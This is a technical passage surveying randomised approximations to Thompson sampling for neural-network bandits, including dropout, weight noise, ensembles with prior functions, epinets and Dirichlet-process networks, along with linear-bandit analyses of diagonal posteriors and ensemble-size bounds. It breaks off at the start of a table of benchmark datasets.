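A Thompson-sampling agent needs only a draw from the posterior, not the covariance matrix that the Laplace and neural-linear methods compute. Several methods therefore randomise the network or its training and treat each random version as a draw. They work well for exploration if the versions disagree where the agent has little data and agree more closely as data accumulate. Most of the methods do not meet one of these conditions.

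The table gives the computational requirements for the example network above, which has seven inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 11,001 weights.

| Method | What is random | Trained weights | Work for a new draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Which units are switched off | 11,001 | One forward pass |
| Parameter noise | Gaussian noise on the trained weights | 11,001 | One forward pass |
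| Noisy network | Gaussian noise whose size the network learns | 22,002 | One forward pass |
| Langevin sampling | Noise in the training steps | 11,001 | More training steps |
| Bootstrapped ensemble of ten | Each member's data and starting weights | 110,010 | One forward pass |
| Epinet | An index fed to a small extra network | 13,004 | One pass through the small network |
| Dirichlet-process network | The weight of each observation in the loss | 11,001 | A training run |

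### MC dropout

Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off each unit with a fixed probability on every training pass. Practitioners normally turn it off for prediction, but MC dropout leaves it on, so each pass uses a random part of the network and gives a different prediction. To act, the agent draws one random mask, uses it to predict the reward of every action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. This requires no change to a network already trained with dropout, and no more computation than a greedy agent.

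*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives dropout a Bayesian justification. It treats a layer's weights as random, with W = M·diag(z), where M is a fixed matrix and z is a vector of random zeros and ones. Variational inference finds the M that brings this distribution closest to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks Gaussian processes in layers. If the fit to the data is estimated with a single random mask per observation, and the divergence from the prior is approximated by a weight penalty, the objective becomes the usual dropout loss with weight decay. On this reading, training a network with dropout fits an approximate posterior.

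On ten regression datasets, MC dropout had a better predictive log-likelihood than an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, another Bayesian approximation. The scores include a separate term for observation noise, which Gal and Ghahramani tuned on validation data, so the scores are only a weak test of MC dropout's epistemic uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani also tried dropout for exploration, with an agent that collected red circles and avoided green ones in a two-dimensional world. With Thompson sampling and a dropout rate of 0.1, the agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an epsilon-greedy agent. The Thompson sampling agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, because it was still sampling random moves when the epsilon-greedy agent had stopped exploring.

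#### The spread does not shrink

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that this is a general defect. Consider an arm whose reward the network predicts with a single weight w, a keep rate of 0.8 and no weight decay. Most software divides the units it keeps by the keep rate, so the prediction is w/0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If every reward is 1, the expected squared error is

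0.8(1 − w/0.8)² + 0.2

which is smallest at w = 0.8. The sampled value is therefore 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, after ten rewards or ten million. (Without the division, the trained weight is 1 and the samples are the same.)

Suppose the other arm is known to give a reward of 0.5. The agent chooses it whenever the sampled value is 0, which is 20% of the time, and loses 0.5 each time. Its expected regret stays at 0.1 per step, which adds up to 1,000 after 10,000 steps. With the N(0, 1) prior and unit noise variance used earlier, the exact posterior after 99 pulls is N(0.99, 0.01), and about one draw in two million falls below 0.5.

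Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrected a derivation in the workshop paper and kept its conclusion. With d units and keep rate p, the dropout distribution of a linear model has mean μ and standard deviation

σ = μ√((1 − p)/(dp))

The ratio of σ to μ does not depend on the number of observations. More generally, duplicating every observation in any network's dataset leaves its dropout distribution the same, because the average loss is unchanged. The paper also proves that a dropout agent's regret grows linearly on a simple two-armed problem.

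The regret this causes depends on the size of the network and the gap between the arms. If the arms give rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 and each has 20 units with a keep rate of 0.8, the agent picks the worse arm about 13% of the time, for a regret of roughly 130 over 10,000 rounds. With 100 units per arm, it picks the worse arm about 0.5% of the time and the regret falls to about 5. Regret grows linearly in both cases, but in the wider network it may be too small to matter in a short run. The problem also occurs in nonlinear models. In an experiment in the appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the dropout distribution of a network with two hidden layers of 20 units did not converge with more data, whereas a bootstrapped ensemble behaved much more reasonably.

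#### Learning the dropout rate

One remedy is to lower the dropout rate as data accumulate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the rate has to reach zero in the limit, and they make it a parameter that the network learns. The variational objective already contains a term that rewards the entropy of the mask, which is highest at a rate of 0.5, but the term's weight per observation falls as 1/N. Masks of exact zeros and ones have no useful gradient with respect to the rate, so the method replaces them with a smooth function of a uniform random number that almost always gives a value close to 0 or 1.

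In the one-weight example, dropping the unit costs a squared error of 1, so the objective for N observations with unit noise variance is Nq/2 − H(q), where q is the dropout rate, H is the entropy, and the weight penalty is left out. The minimum is at

q = 1/(1 + e^(N/2))

This is 0.27 after two observations and 0.007 after ten, so the linear regret disappears.

The learned dropout rate falls more slowly in larger networks because the entropy term grows with the number of units. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on data from a straight line plus noise. The learned rates started near 0.5 with 10 observations and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, although the epistemic uncertainty shrank. In a task where an agent balances a pendulum on a cart, learned rates matched the reward of the fixed rate of 0.1 that earlier researchers had found by grid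 search. Learning the rate is useful in practice because a bandit agent cannot restart its run to search for one.

Even with a learned dropout rate, σ remains linked to μ. If the agent in the one-weight example pulls the arm once and gets 0, the trained weight is 0 and every sample is 0 at any dropout rate. The agent then never tries that arm again, even if its average reward is 0.9. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, no dropout rate lets MC dropout give increased uncertainty between two well-separated groups of data on which the network is confident.

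### Noise in the weights

Parameter noise adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every trained weight and takes the action that the perturbed network ranks highest. Training uses the unperturbed network. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues proposed it for reinforcement learning in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017). They draw the noise once per episode, the series of steps an agent takes before starting again, so the agent responds to the same situation in the same way throughout the episode. Epsilon-greedy instead decides independently at each step whether to act at random.

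Choosing σ directly is hard because the same noise can badly disrupt one layer and barely affect another. Plappert and colleagues normalise the activations within each layer so that one σ suits all layers, then adjust σ according to its effect on behaviour. If the perturbed network's choices are closer to the original's than a threshold δ, they multiply σ by α; otherwise they divide it by α. For discrete actions, they set δ to the divergence between a greedy policy and an epsilon-greedy one, which is −ln(1 − ε + ε/K) for K actions. With ε = 0.1 and five actions, δ is 0.083.

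The size of the noise therefore depends on a schedule for ε and not on the data. In the earlier example, the agent pulled an arm ten times, always in context (1, 0), and the exact posterior variance of the reward was 1/11 in that context and 1 in context (0, 1). Parameter noise in the same linear model gives a variance of σ² in both, so the agent explores the familiar context as much as the new one. Riquelme and colleagues set the noise scale the same way in their bandits, with an ε that declines linearly.

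Consistent noise can still help where independent random actions fail. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, agents with other kinds of noise settled into flipping onto their backs and wriggling forward. The agent with parameter noise started the same way but kept trying alternatives and soon found a better gait.

#### Learning the size of the noise

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, learn the scale of the noise by gradient descent. Each weight becomes μ + σε, where ε is random, and training adjusts both μ and σ to reduce the usual loss, averaged over the noise. This doubles the number of parameters in each noisy layer. To reduce the number of random draws, a layer with p inputs and q outputs can draw one value per input and one per output, then multiply them in pairs to get the noise for each weight. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs then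 needs 200 draws instead of 10,100.

Nothing in a noisy network's loss preserves noise where there is data. For an arm that always pays 1, the average loss of a single weight with mean μ and standard deviation σ is (1 − μ)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0, whether the agent has pulled the arm once or a thousand times. A fully trained noisy network therefore keeps no noise in this example, whereas dropout keeps too much. In practice training stops early, so the remaining noise depends on the number of gradient steps rather than the amount of data. Noise does remain, as it should, on the weight of an input feature that has always been 0, because that weight gets no gradient and its σ stays at the starting value. Fortunato and colleagues note that the distribution need not approach a posterior.

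#### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling also adds noise to the weights, but during training and in an amount that theory fixes. If L is the negative log-posterior, each step with learning rate η is

θ ← θ − (η/2)∇L(θ) + √η·ν

where ν is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the weights towards the peak and the noise pushes them away, and after many small steps the weights are approximately a draw from the posterior. The stochastic-gradient version estimates ∇L from a mini-batch, whose sampling error adds noise of its own. This extra noise has a standard deviation proportional to η, so it becomes negligible next to √η only as η shrinks, and Riquelme and colleagues stress that the approximation holds only if the learning rate goes to zero. A tiny learning rate means slow movement, which is awkward in a bandit because the posterior changes with every reward. Riquelme and colleagues therefore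 tested two variants: stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, which rescales the steps using an estimate of the curvature, and a version that keeps the learning rate constant and relies on mini-batch noise alone.

### Bootstrapped ensembles

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular data by recomputing it on resampled datasets. With a fixed dataset of n observations, each resample draws n of them with replacement. A bandit's dataset grows one observation at a time, so Riquelme and colleagues run the bootstrap online:

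1. Create several networks with different random starting weights, each with its own empty dataset.
2. In each round, pick one network uniformly at random and take the action that it ranks highest.
3. Add the new observation to each dataset independently with probability p.
4. Train each network on its own dataset.

The main tests used five or ten networks, with p set to 0.8 or 1. When p is 1, the datasets are identical, and the networks differ only in their starting weights and the random order of their training data.

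The choice of p affects the spread. Suppose the agent estimates an arm's average reward from n pulls whose rewards have standard deviation s. The averages of the resampled datasets then have a standard deviation of about

(s/√n)·√((1 − p)/p)

At p = 0.5, the spread from resampling equals the usual standard error, s/√n, which is about right. This setting is called the double-or-nothing bootstrap because it is equivalent to giving each observation a weight of 0 or 2. At p = 0.8, the spread is half the standard error, and any remaining disagreement between the networks has to come from their starting weights. In both cases the spread from resampling falls as 1/√n, whereas dropout's does not.

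A ten-member ensemble requires training and storing ten networks, though the agent needs only one to act. Implementations often share the early layers among members, which saves most of the computation. A small ensemble also gives coarse action probabilities, which are multiples of 10% with ten members. If an arm has a 3% posterior probability of being the best and the members are independent posterior draws, there is a 74% chance that none of them favours it. The agent then ignores the arm until further training changes a member's ranking. For linear bandits, theorems relate the number of members to the regret.

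#### Agreement where no reward has appeared

Resampling can only reuse outcomes that the agent has already seen. Suppose a new advertisement has a click rate of 5% and the alternative has a known click rate of 2%. There is a 36% chance that the first 20 viewers of the new advertisement all ignore it. Every resample then consists of zeros, every ensemble member learns to predict 0, and the agent permanently returns to the worse advertisement. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior on the click rate would have the posterior Beta(1, 21), which still gives a 65% probability that the rate is above 2%.

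The random starting weights don't reliably prevent this. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer point out that in a reinforcement-learning problem with no rewards so far, every ensemble member may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in situations the agent has never reached. The agent then has no reason to explore.

#### Uncertainty over many steps

Ensembles do have an advantage when rewards are delayed. A deep Q-network (DQN) predicts the total future reward of each action, and is trained to match the immediate reward plus its own prediction for the next situation. If situation A always leads to situation B without a reward, and the value of B has the posterior N(μ, σ²), then the value of A should have the same posterior. But if a method trains a random prediction for A on independent draws of the target for B, using squared error, the best solution is to predict exactly μ every time, which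 loses all the uncertainty about B. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer made this objection to variational methods in general, and it applies to noisy networks and to dropout.

In an ensemble, each member trains on targets computed from its own value estimates. A member that is optimistic about one state becomes optimistic about the states that lead to it, so the members' disagreement carries over to those earlier states. Ian Osband and others introduced this design in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016). The agent picks one member at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, so it can follow an optimistic member through many unrewarded steps.

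### Prior functions

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer add a fixed random network pₖ to each member k of the ensemble. The member's prediction is fₖ(x) + pₖ(x), and training adjusts only fₖ to make the sum fit the data. Where there are data, fₖ learns to offset pₖ, so the members' predictions agree. Elsewhere, the predictions still differ because the random networks do.

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this procedure gives exact posterior samples if each member also trains on noisy copies of the rewards. The arm with the N(0, 1) prior and unit noise variance shows why. Draw a prior value θ̃ from N(0, 1), add N(0, 1) noise to each of the n rewards, and choose θ to minimise

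Σ(noisy reward − θ̃ − θ)² + θ²

The sampled average reward is then

θ̃ + θ = (θ̃ + n·ȳ)/(n + 1)

where ȳ is the mean of the noisy rewards. If the real rewards have mean m, the sample has mean nm/(n + 1). Its variance is 1/(n + 1)² from the prior value plus n/(n + 1)² from the noise, which add up to 1/(n + 1). This is the exact posterior.

| Pulls of the arm | Variance from the prior value | Variance from the noisy rewards | Total |
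|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

All of the uncertainty comes from the prior value before the first pull, and most of it comes from the reward noise after a few pulls. An ensemble without prior functions therefore errs mainly at the start, when the agent decides which arms to drop. With prior functions but no reward noise, the standard deviation after n pulls would be 1/(n + 1) instead of 1/√(n + 1), which is half the correct value after three pulls.

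For deep networks the paper replaces the Gaussian noise with the double-or-nothing bootstrap, and the result is no longer an exact posterior. The designer also has to choose the scale of the prior functions. In a version of the cart-and-pole task that penalizes movement and gives a reward only while the pole is upright, agents with a small scale learned to stand still, while agents with a large scale took longer to unlearn their priors. At a well-chosen scale, the ensemble with prior functions was the only method tested that ever earned a positive reward. The other methods included epsilon-greedy and an ensemble without prior functions.

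An alternative is to penalise each member's distance from its own random starting weights. In the linear model this is also exact, but in deep networks it gave little or no benefit. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer suggest that this is because a network has far more weights than outputs, so constraining the weights does little to constrain the predictions. They also note that starting weights affect how well a network trains, and that the additive version lets designers choose them for that purpose alone.

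### The epinet

An epinet aims to replace the ensemble with one small network. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary network μ(x), which they call the base network, and write the combined prediction as

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Here φ(x) denotes features from the base network, such as the outputs of its last hidden layer, and z is a random index drawn from a standard normal distribution with a few dimensions. The epinet σ is itself a sum of two networks, a trainable one and a fixed random one that works as a prior function:

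σ(φ, z) = g(φ, z)ᵀz + σ_prior(φ, z)

Training averages the loss over several random values of z, and the epinet's gradients do not update the features φ. If the predictions at some input vary with z, the network is uncertain there.

To act, the agent draws one z and takes the action with the highest f(x, z). In reinforcement learning, it keeps the same z for a whole episode. The base network needs only one pass per context, however many values of z the agent tries. The designer can also add an epinet to a large pretrained network without retraining the pretrained network.

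A last-layer regression can be written in the same form. If the posterior of the output weights is N(m, Σ) and Σ = LLᵀ, then a draw of the predicted reward is φᵀm + (Lᵀφ)ᵀz. Here g is linear in the features, and L comes from a formula. An epinet learns g by gradient descent, which allows nonlinear functions of φ and z but loses the guarantee that the spread has the right size. An ensemble also has this form, with z as the index of the member to use. *Epistemic Neural Networks* defines its title term to include any network with a random index of this kind.

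*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gave its bandit agents an epinet with an eight-dimensional index and a trainable network g with two hidden layers of 15 units, the settings that had worked best on a separate prediction problem. With 100 features and a single output, g adds 2,003 weights, while nine more copies of the example network would add 99,009. The difference grows with the size of the base network. On the ImageNet image dataset, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of them.

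An epinet that reads only φ(x), like neural-linear, cannot distinguish two contexts with the same features. The 2023 version avoids this by letting the prior part read the raw input x. However, its training loss adds no noise to the rewards. In the one-arm model above, the spread therefore shrinks as 1/(n + 1), so the agent would become confident too quickly unless a larger prior scale made up for it.

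### Dirichlet-process networks

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, places the prior on the distribution that generates the data. An agent that knew the true distribution of contexts and rewards could train a network on it, so uncertainty about the network comes from uncertainty about that distribution. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a distribution over probability distributions. Its parameters are a base distribution F₀ of plausible observations and a concentration α, the number of real observations the prior counts as. After n observations, the posterior is also a Dirichlet process, centred on a mixture that gives weight n/(α + n) to the data and α/(α + n) to F₀. With α = 5, the prior has half the weight after five observations and 5% after 95.

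One draw from the resulting posterior over networks takes three steps:

1. Draw a number of synthetic observations from F₀, each with a context and a reward.
2. Draw random weights for the real and synthetic observations, which add up to 1.
3. Train a network to minimise the weighted loss.

The weights come from stick-breaking, which starts with a stick of length 1, breaks off a random fraction for the first observation, then a random fraction of what is left for the next, and so on. As α goes to zero, the synthetic observations lose their weight and the method becomes the Bayesian bootstrap, which randomly reweights the real observations instead of resampling them. Like the ordinary bootstrap, it gives no weight to rewards that have not yet been observed.

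Synthetic data fix the problem with the advertisement that 20 viewers ignored. If F₀ generates a click or no click with equal probability and α is 2, the total weight on clicks follows a Beta(1, 21) distribution. This is the same posterior that the uniform prior gave, and the agent will try the advertisement again. In a contextual problem, F₀ also covers contexts that the agent has not visited, so sampled networks differ there.

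This method keeps only one network in memory, whereas an ensemble with prior functions needs two per member. Vashishtha reports that it solved DeepSea, an exploration puzzle, at a depth of 50. But each new draw requires more training. In reinforcement learning the agent needs one draw per episode, and Vashishtha's agent saves time by starting each training run from the previous network. A bandit agent that used a fresh draw in every round would have to retrain each time. The choice of F₀ also matters more than the choice of random networks in a prior function, since the designer has to specify which contexts and rewards are plausible. If the synthetic rewards are all lower than the reward from a familiar action, the networks will predict low rewards for anything new, and the agent will have little reason to explore it.

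## A linear bandit, where the exact posterior is known

Bayesian linear regression gives the exact posterior after every reward, so Riquelme and colleagues could degrade it in the same ways that neural-network approximations do and measure the resulting regret.

### Two ways to drop the correlations

An arm with d features has a posterior N(μ, Σ) over its weights, where the d × d covariance matrix Σ here includes the noise variance. The covariance-diagonal posterior keeps the diagonal of Σ and sets the other entries to zero. The precision-diagonal posterior does the same to the precision matrix Σ⁻¹ and then inverts the result. In a linear model, mean-field variational inference and the diagonal Laplace approximation both give the precision-diagonal posterior.

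Riquelme and colleagues ran Thompson sampling with all three posteriors on bandits with 20 arms and either 15 or 30 features. The precision-diagonal posterior had lower regret than the exact one. The covariance-diagonal posterior did badly, especially with 30 features.

An example with two features shows how the approximations differ. Suppose the posterior covariance matrix of an arm's weights is Σ = [1 0.9; 0.9 1]. The agent would have almost exactly this covariance after five pulls in context (1, −1), with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1.9 for each weight. These pulls give a precise estimate of the difference between the two weights but no information about their sum. The diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are 5.26, so the precision-diagonal posterior gives each weight a variance of 1/5.26 = 0.19. The table also shows how often the agent would choose this arm if another arm's mean reward were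 known to be 1 higher than this arm's estimate.

| Posterior | Variance in context (1, −1) | Chosen there | Variance in context (1, 1) | Chosen there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2 | 1% | 3.8 | 30% |
| Covariance-diagonal | 2 | 24% | 2 | 24% |
| Precision-diagonal | 0.38 | 5% | 0.38 | 5% |

The covariance-diagonal agent keeps exploring a context it has already learned, while the precision-diagonal agent barely explores the one it has learned nothing about. The precision-diagonal agent explores too little because its variance for the first weight, 0.19, is the variance that weight would have if the second were known. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses this fact to prove that a diagonal Gaussian cannot match both the variances and the precisions of a correlated one. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that the variational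 solution always understates both the entropy and each component's variance. It also identifies cases where the entropy gap per component vanishes as the dimension grows, although every variance stays too small by a constant factor.

Too much variance was much more costly than too little in the 20-arm test. One way to see why is to ask how plausible the sampled weights are. For a draw β, the quantity

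(β − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(β − μ)

adds up the squared changes in the arm's predictions over all its past contexts, in units of the noise variance, plus a term for the prior. Draws from the exact posterior average d on this measure. So do draws from the precision-diagonal posterior, because each weight contributes its precision times the reciprocal of that precision. Covariance-diagonal draws average 10.5 in the example, instead of 2. If every pair of weights has a correlation of 0.9, they average 140 instead of 15 with 15 features, and 290 instead of 30 with 30 features. This fits the explanation that Riquelme and colleagues gave, which is that the agent over-explores in many dimensions at once and repeatedly acts on implausible models.

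The precision-diagonal posterior therefore has about the right amount of variation in contexts like those in the arm's data, and too little elsewhere. When new contexts resemble old ones, having too little variation elsewhere seldom matters, and it may even help, since exploring less can give better results in a short run.

The same approximation explored too little in a different linear problem, which Phan and colleagues ran for 3,000 rounds with 50 arms and strongly correlated average rewards. Their random prior gives each arm's average reward a variance of about 0.33, but only about 0.002 once the other 49 averages are known. The approximation uses the smaller variance, so the agent starts with a standard deviation of about 0.04 per arm instead of 0.58 and is nearly greedy after its first few rewards. The problem has no contexts, so varied contexts can't make up for the missing exploration.

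### The feedback loop

Two agents with different posteriors soon collect different data too. Riquelme and colleagues separated the two effects in a bandit with six arms and 20 features, comparing posteriors after 500 pulls. Two runs of exact Thompson sampling produced mostly similar posteriors, except for arms that were best in only a few contexts. The posteriors of an exact agent and a covariance-diagonal agent, each with its own data, differed much more. When the researchers computed the covariance-diagonal posterior from the exact agent's data, it differed from the exact posterior by little more than the missing correlations.

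Phan and colleagues measured how much of the regret comes from the data. They had one sampler gather the data while another chose actions from the resulting posterior, and counted the second sampler's regret.

- **Approximations that explore too little.** These were the narrowed posterior from their two-arm simulation, small ensembles and the precision-diagonal posterior. Their regret fell significantly when exact Thompson sampling gathered the data. Exact sampling on the data they had gathered did about as badly as they did.
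- **The approximation that explores too much.** This was the widened posterior from the same simulation. Its regret hardly changed when exact sampling gathered the data, and exact sampling on its data did as well as usual.

An agent whose posterior is too narrow therefore performs badly mainly because it collects poor data, whereas one whose posterior is too wide collects good data but still chooses poor actions.

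The distance between an approximation and the exact posterior on the same data is therefore a poor guide to regret. The usual distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on direction. The covariance-diagonal posterior minimises the divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation, and the precision-diagonal posterior minimises it in the reverse direction. In the two-feature example, both minimum values are 0.83, although one agent explores the familiar context too much and the other explores the unfamiliar one too little.

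### Stopping the optimisation early

In a linear model, a formula gives the mean-field solution. Bayes by Backprop approximates the same solution by gradient descent, so any difference in regret between the two comes from the optimisation. Riquelme and colleagues compared them on a linear bandit and on a bandit built from the Statlog dataset. Bayes by Backprop improved slowly with more training epochs between decisions, but the exact mean-field solution always did better. The number of training epochs made far more difference than the choice between the mean-field solution and the exact posterior.

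One likely reason is that the spread can converge much more slowly than the mean. Suppose a model has one weight, 1,000 observations and a noise variance of 1, so the correct standard deviation is 0.032. Training minimises the average loss per observation by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, and adjusts the logarithm of the standard deviation, a common way to keep it positive. After 500 steps, the error in the mean has fallen by 99%, but the standard deviation has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, which would be correct for 14 observations. The gradient on the logarithm is proportional to the variance, so it weakens as the variance shrinks.

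In supervised learning, the remedy is to train until convergence. A bandit agent would have to do this after every batch of rewards, which Riquelme and colleagues consider an unreasonable amount of computation. They suspect that partial convergence also explains the poor results of black-box α-divergence minimisation, a related method.

### When a constant error produces linear regret

Phan and colleagues showed that a constant error can produce linear regret. This holds for both directions of the divergence, but for different reasons.

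Suppose first that the divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation is at most ε. In each round, an adversary can move a little probability from models in which arm 1 is better to models in which arm 2 is better. If arm 1 is really better by Δ, the agent can lose at least Δ(1 − e^(−ε)) per round, however much data it has. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 0.001 per round, or 10 over 10,000 rounds.

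An agent can explore too little even when the divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior is small. Suppose arm 1's mean reward equals arm 2's plus an unknown offset, and the prior treats the offset as independent of arm 2's mean. Pulling arm 2 then gives no information about which arm is better. If the approximation gives zero probability to every model in which arm 1 is better, the agent never tries arm 1. If the prior gives arm 2 a 90% chance of being better, the divergence stays at ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 forever. If arm 1 is actually better by 0.1, the agent loses 1,000 in expected reward over 10,000 rounds.

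Random exploration fixes this second failure. If the agent picks an arm at random with probability 1/t in round t, it makes only about ten random pulls in 10,000 rounds, but it eventually pulls every arm often enough for the exact posterior to become certain of the best arm. The approximation must then also concentrate on the best arm, because its divergence from the exact posterior is bounded and would grow without limit if it kept choosing arms that the exact posterior had ruled out. The theorem guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if the permitted divergence is large.

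An approximation's chance of choosing a wrong arm can fall slowly as the exact posterior becomes more certain. With a permitted divergence of 1, it may still choose a wrong arm 9.5% of the time when the exact posterior gives the wrong arms a total probability of one in a million, and 4.3% of the time when that probability is one in a trillion.

However, a constant divergence does not always cause linear regret. If the covariance in the two-feature example shrinks in proportion to 1/n, both diagonal posteriors stay at a divergence of 0.83 while their draws converge to the true weights. With the widening factor of 47 from the earlier example, the divergence from the exact posterior to Agrawal and Goyal's widened linear sampler is about 67, yet the sampler's regret does not grow linearly.

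Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, proved a bound that depends on the agent's choices instead of its weights. Let pₜ be the posterior probabilities that each arm is best, given the data the agent has gathered, and let qₜ be the agent's probabilities of choosing each arm. For any agent in a linear bandit with Gaussian prior and noise,

Regret(T) ≤ ι√(dT·H) + η Σₜ √E[h²(qₜ, pₜ)]

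where h is the Hellinger distance between the two sets of probabilities, H is the entropy of the best arm under the prior, and ι and η depend on the scale of the rewards and noise. The regret here is an average over problems drawn from the prior. The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the second is zero if the agent's choices match the posterior.

This bound uses the agent's own data, but the agent cannot make the distance small by neglecting an arm. In the earlier two-arm example, arm B had a 30% chance of being better and the greedy agent never chose it. The squared distance is about 0.32 and stays near that value as long as the agent ignores B. For the second term to grow no faster than √T, the distance has to shrink roughly like 1/√t.

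### How many ensemble members are enough

An ensemble also introduces error by replacing the posterior with a fixed number of draws. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) studied this error in the linear bandit. Each member combines a random prior draw with rewards with added noise, as in the exact version of prior functions, so the members would be independent draws from the exact posterior if the actions were fixed in advance. In a bandit, the actions depend on the members, so the members' random errors affect the data they all train on. Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing a new sample from the posterior in every round.

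Lu and Van Roy argued that, with K arms, an ensemble of

(4K/ε²) ln(4KT/ε³)

members loses at most ε times the gap between the best and worst arms per round, compared with exact Thompson sampling. Qin and colleagues found an error in the proof. It compared the ensemble with the actions Thompson sampling would have taken on the ensemble's data, and treated their regret as that of Thompson sampling on its own data. According to Qin and colleagues, the ensemble example in the paper by Phan and colleagues has the same flaw. Lu and Van Roy's simulations do not depend on the proof. With independent Gaussian arms and 2,000 rounds, the number of members needed to stay within 0.03 per round of exact Thompson sampling grew more slowly than the number of arms.

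The first correct bound, by Qin and colleagues, requires about KT/d ensemble members to match Thompson sampling's rate. For K = 50 arms, d = 20 features and T = 10,000 rounds, that is 25,000 members, more than one per round. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023), in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, reduced this to the order of d log T, even with infinitely many actions, but their regret bound is worse than Thompson sampling's by a factor of d. Lee and Oh (2024) removed that factor, but with K log T members. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, then proved Thompson sampling's rate of d^(3/2)√T with d log T members.

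Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, reduced the number of ensemble members again. Their algorithm replaces the members' accumulated noise whenever the information about some direction in feature space has roughly doubled since the last replacement. The proof then has to control the ensemble only between replacements, and the number of replacements grows logarithmically with T, so the number of members depends on log log T instead of log T.

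| Result | Members needed, without constants | For d = 20, K = 50, T = 10,000 | Regret, without logarithms of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, 2022 | KT/d | 25,000 | √(dT·H), averaged over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues, 2023 | d log T | 184 | d^(5/2)√T |
| Lee and Oh, 2024 | K log T | 461 | d^(3/2)√T |
| Janz and colleagues, 2026 | d log T | 184 | d^(3/2)√T |
| Hwang and Oh, 2026 | d log d + d log log T | 104 | d^(3/2)√T |

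The missing constants are large. The 2026 theorem of Janz and colleagues requires at least 2,000·d·ln(T/δ) members, where δ sets the permitted chance of failure. With δ = 0.05 and the values in the table, that is about 490,000 members for a run of 10,000 rounds. The theorems describe how the requirement grows, but not how many networks a practitioner should train.

The number of ensemble members cannot fall much below d in general. Janz and colleagues proved in the same paper that if the agent can choose any action in the unit ball and has at most d/2 members, then on some problems its regret is at least T/4 with probability at least one half. The members' random vectors initially span a subspace of at most d/2 dimensions. The agent only takes actions in that subspace, so it never learns anything about the other directions. This argument depends on the agent choosing its own directions. In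 a contextual bandit, the arriving contexts can supply directions that the ensemble would not have tried, so a ten-member ensemble on 100 features need not fail in this way.

Ensembles have no clear advantage in the linear bandit itself because Thompson sampling has a closed form there, as Janz and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. In a later paper, they put the work per round at about d² operations for Thompson sampling, while an ensemble large enough to avoid linear regret needs at least as many operations as multiplying two d × d matrices. In experiments, Hwang and Oh nevertheless found that ensembles had regret comparable to that of other randomised methods and a lower total running time, with a saving that increased with d. They describe this as the first empirical evidence that ensembles can be a computationally efficient alternative to Thompson sampling.

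Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, extended the theory to nonlinear rewards with a fixed, finite set of arms. For neural networks, the regret bound has the same form as in the linear case, with d replaced by an effective dimension computed from the neural tangent kernel. For generalised linear models, which pass a linear score through a known curve such as the logistic function, the bound is d^(3/2)√T + d⁴, up to logarithmic factors. With 20 features, the d⁴ term is 160,000 and remains larger than the √T term until about 3 million rounds.

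## Bandits built from real datasets

Hiding the labels from the agent turns any labelled dataset into a bandit. In each round the agent gets the features of one example, guesses its label and receives a reward for that guess. The experimenter knows the label and can therefore work out what every other guess would have earned and compute the regret.

### From labels to rewards

The usual reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one, so the regret is the number of mistakes. The mushroom bandit uses larger rewards and penalties. The agent sees 22 attributes of a mushroom and decides whether to eat it. Eating a safe mushroom gives +5. Eating a poisonous one gives +5 or −35 with equal probability, an average of −15. Refusing always gives 0.

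When Riquelme and colleagues ran this bandit for 50,000 rounds, an agent choosing at random had an average regret of 4.9 per round, which implies that about 52% of the mushrooms were safe. An agent that never eats has a regret of 5 on each safe mushroom, or about 2.6 per round, which is 53% of the random agent's regret. It learns nothing, because the reward for refusing is 0 whether or not the mushroom is safe. A greedy agent that is poisoned a few times early on can therefore stop eating permanently.

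Deliberate exploration matters less when the agent guesses labels. A wrong guess earns a reward of 0, which lowers the agent's prediction for that label in similar contexts, so even a greedy agent soon tries another one.

### The 2018 benchmark

Riquelme and colleagues built bandits from eight datasets, which differ greatly in size.

| Dataset | Context | Actions | Rounds |
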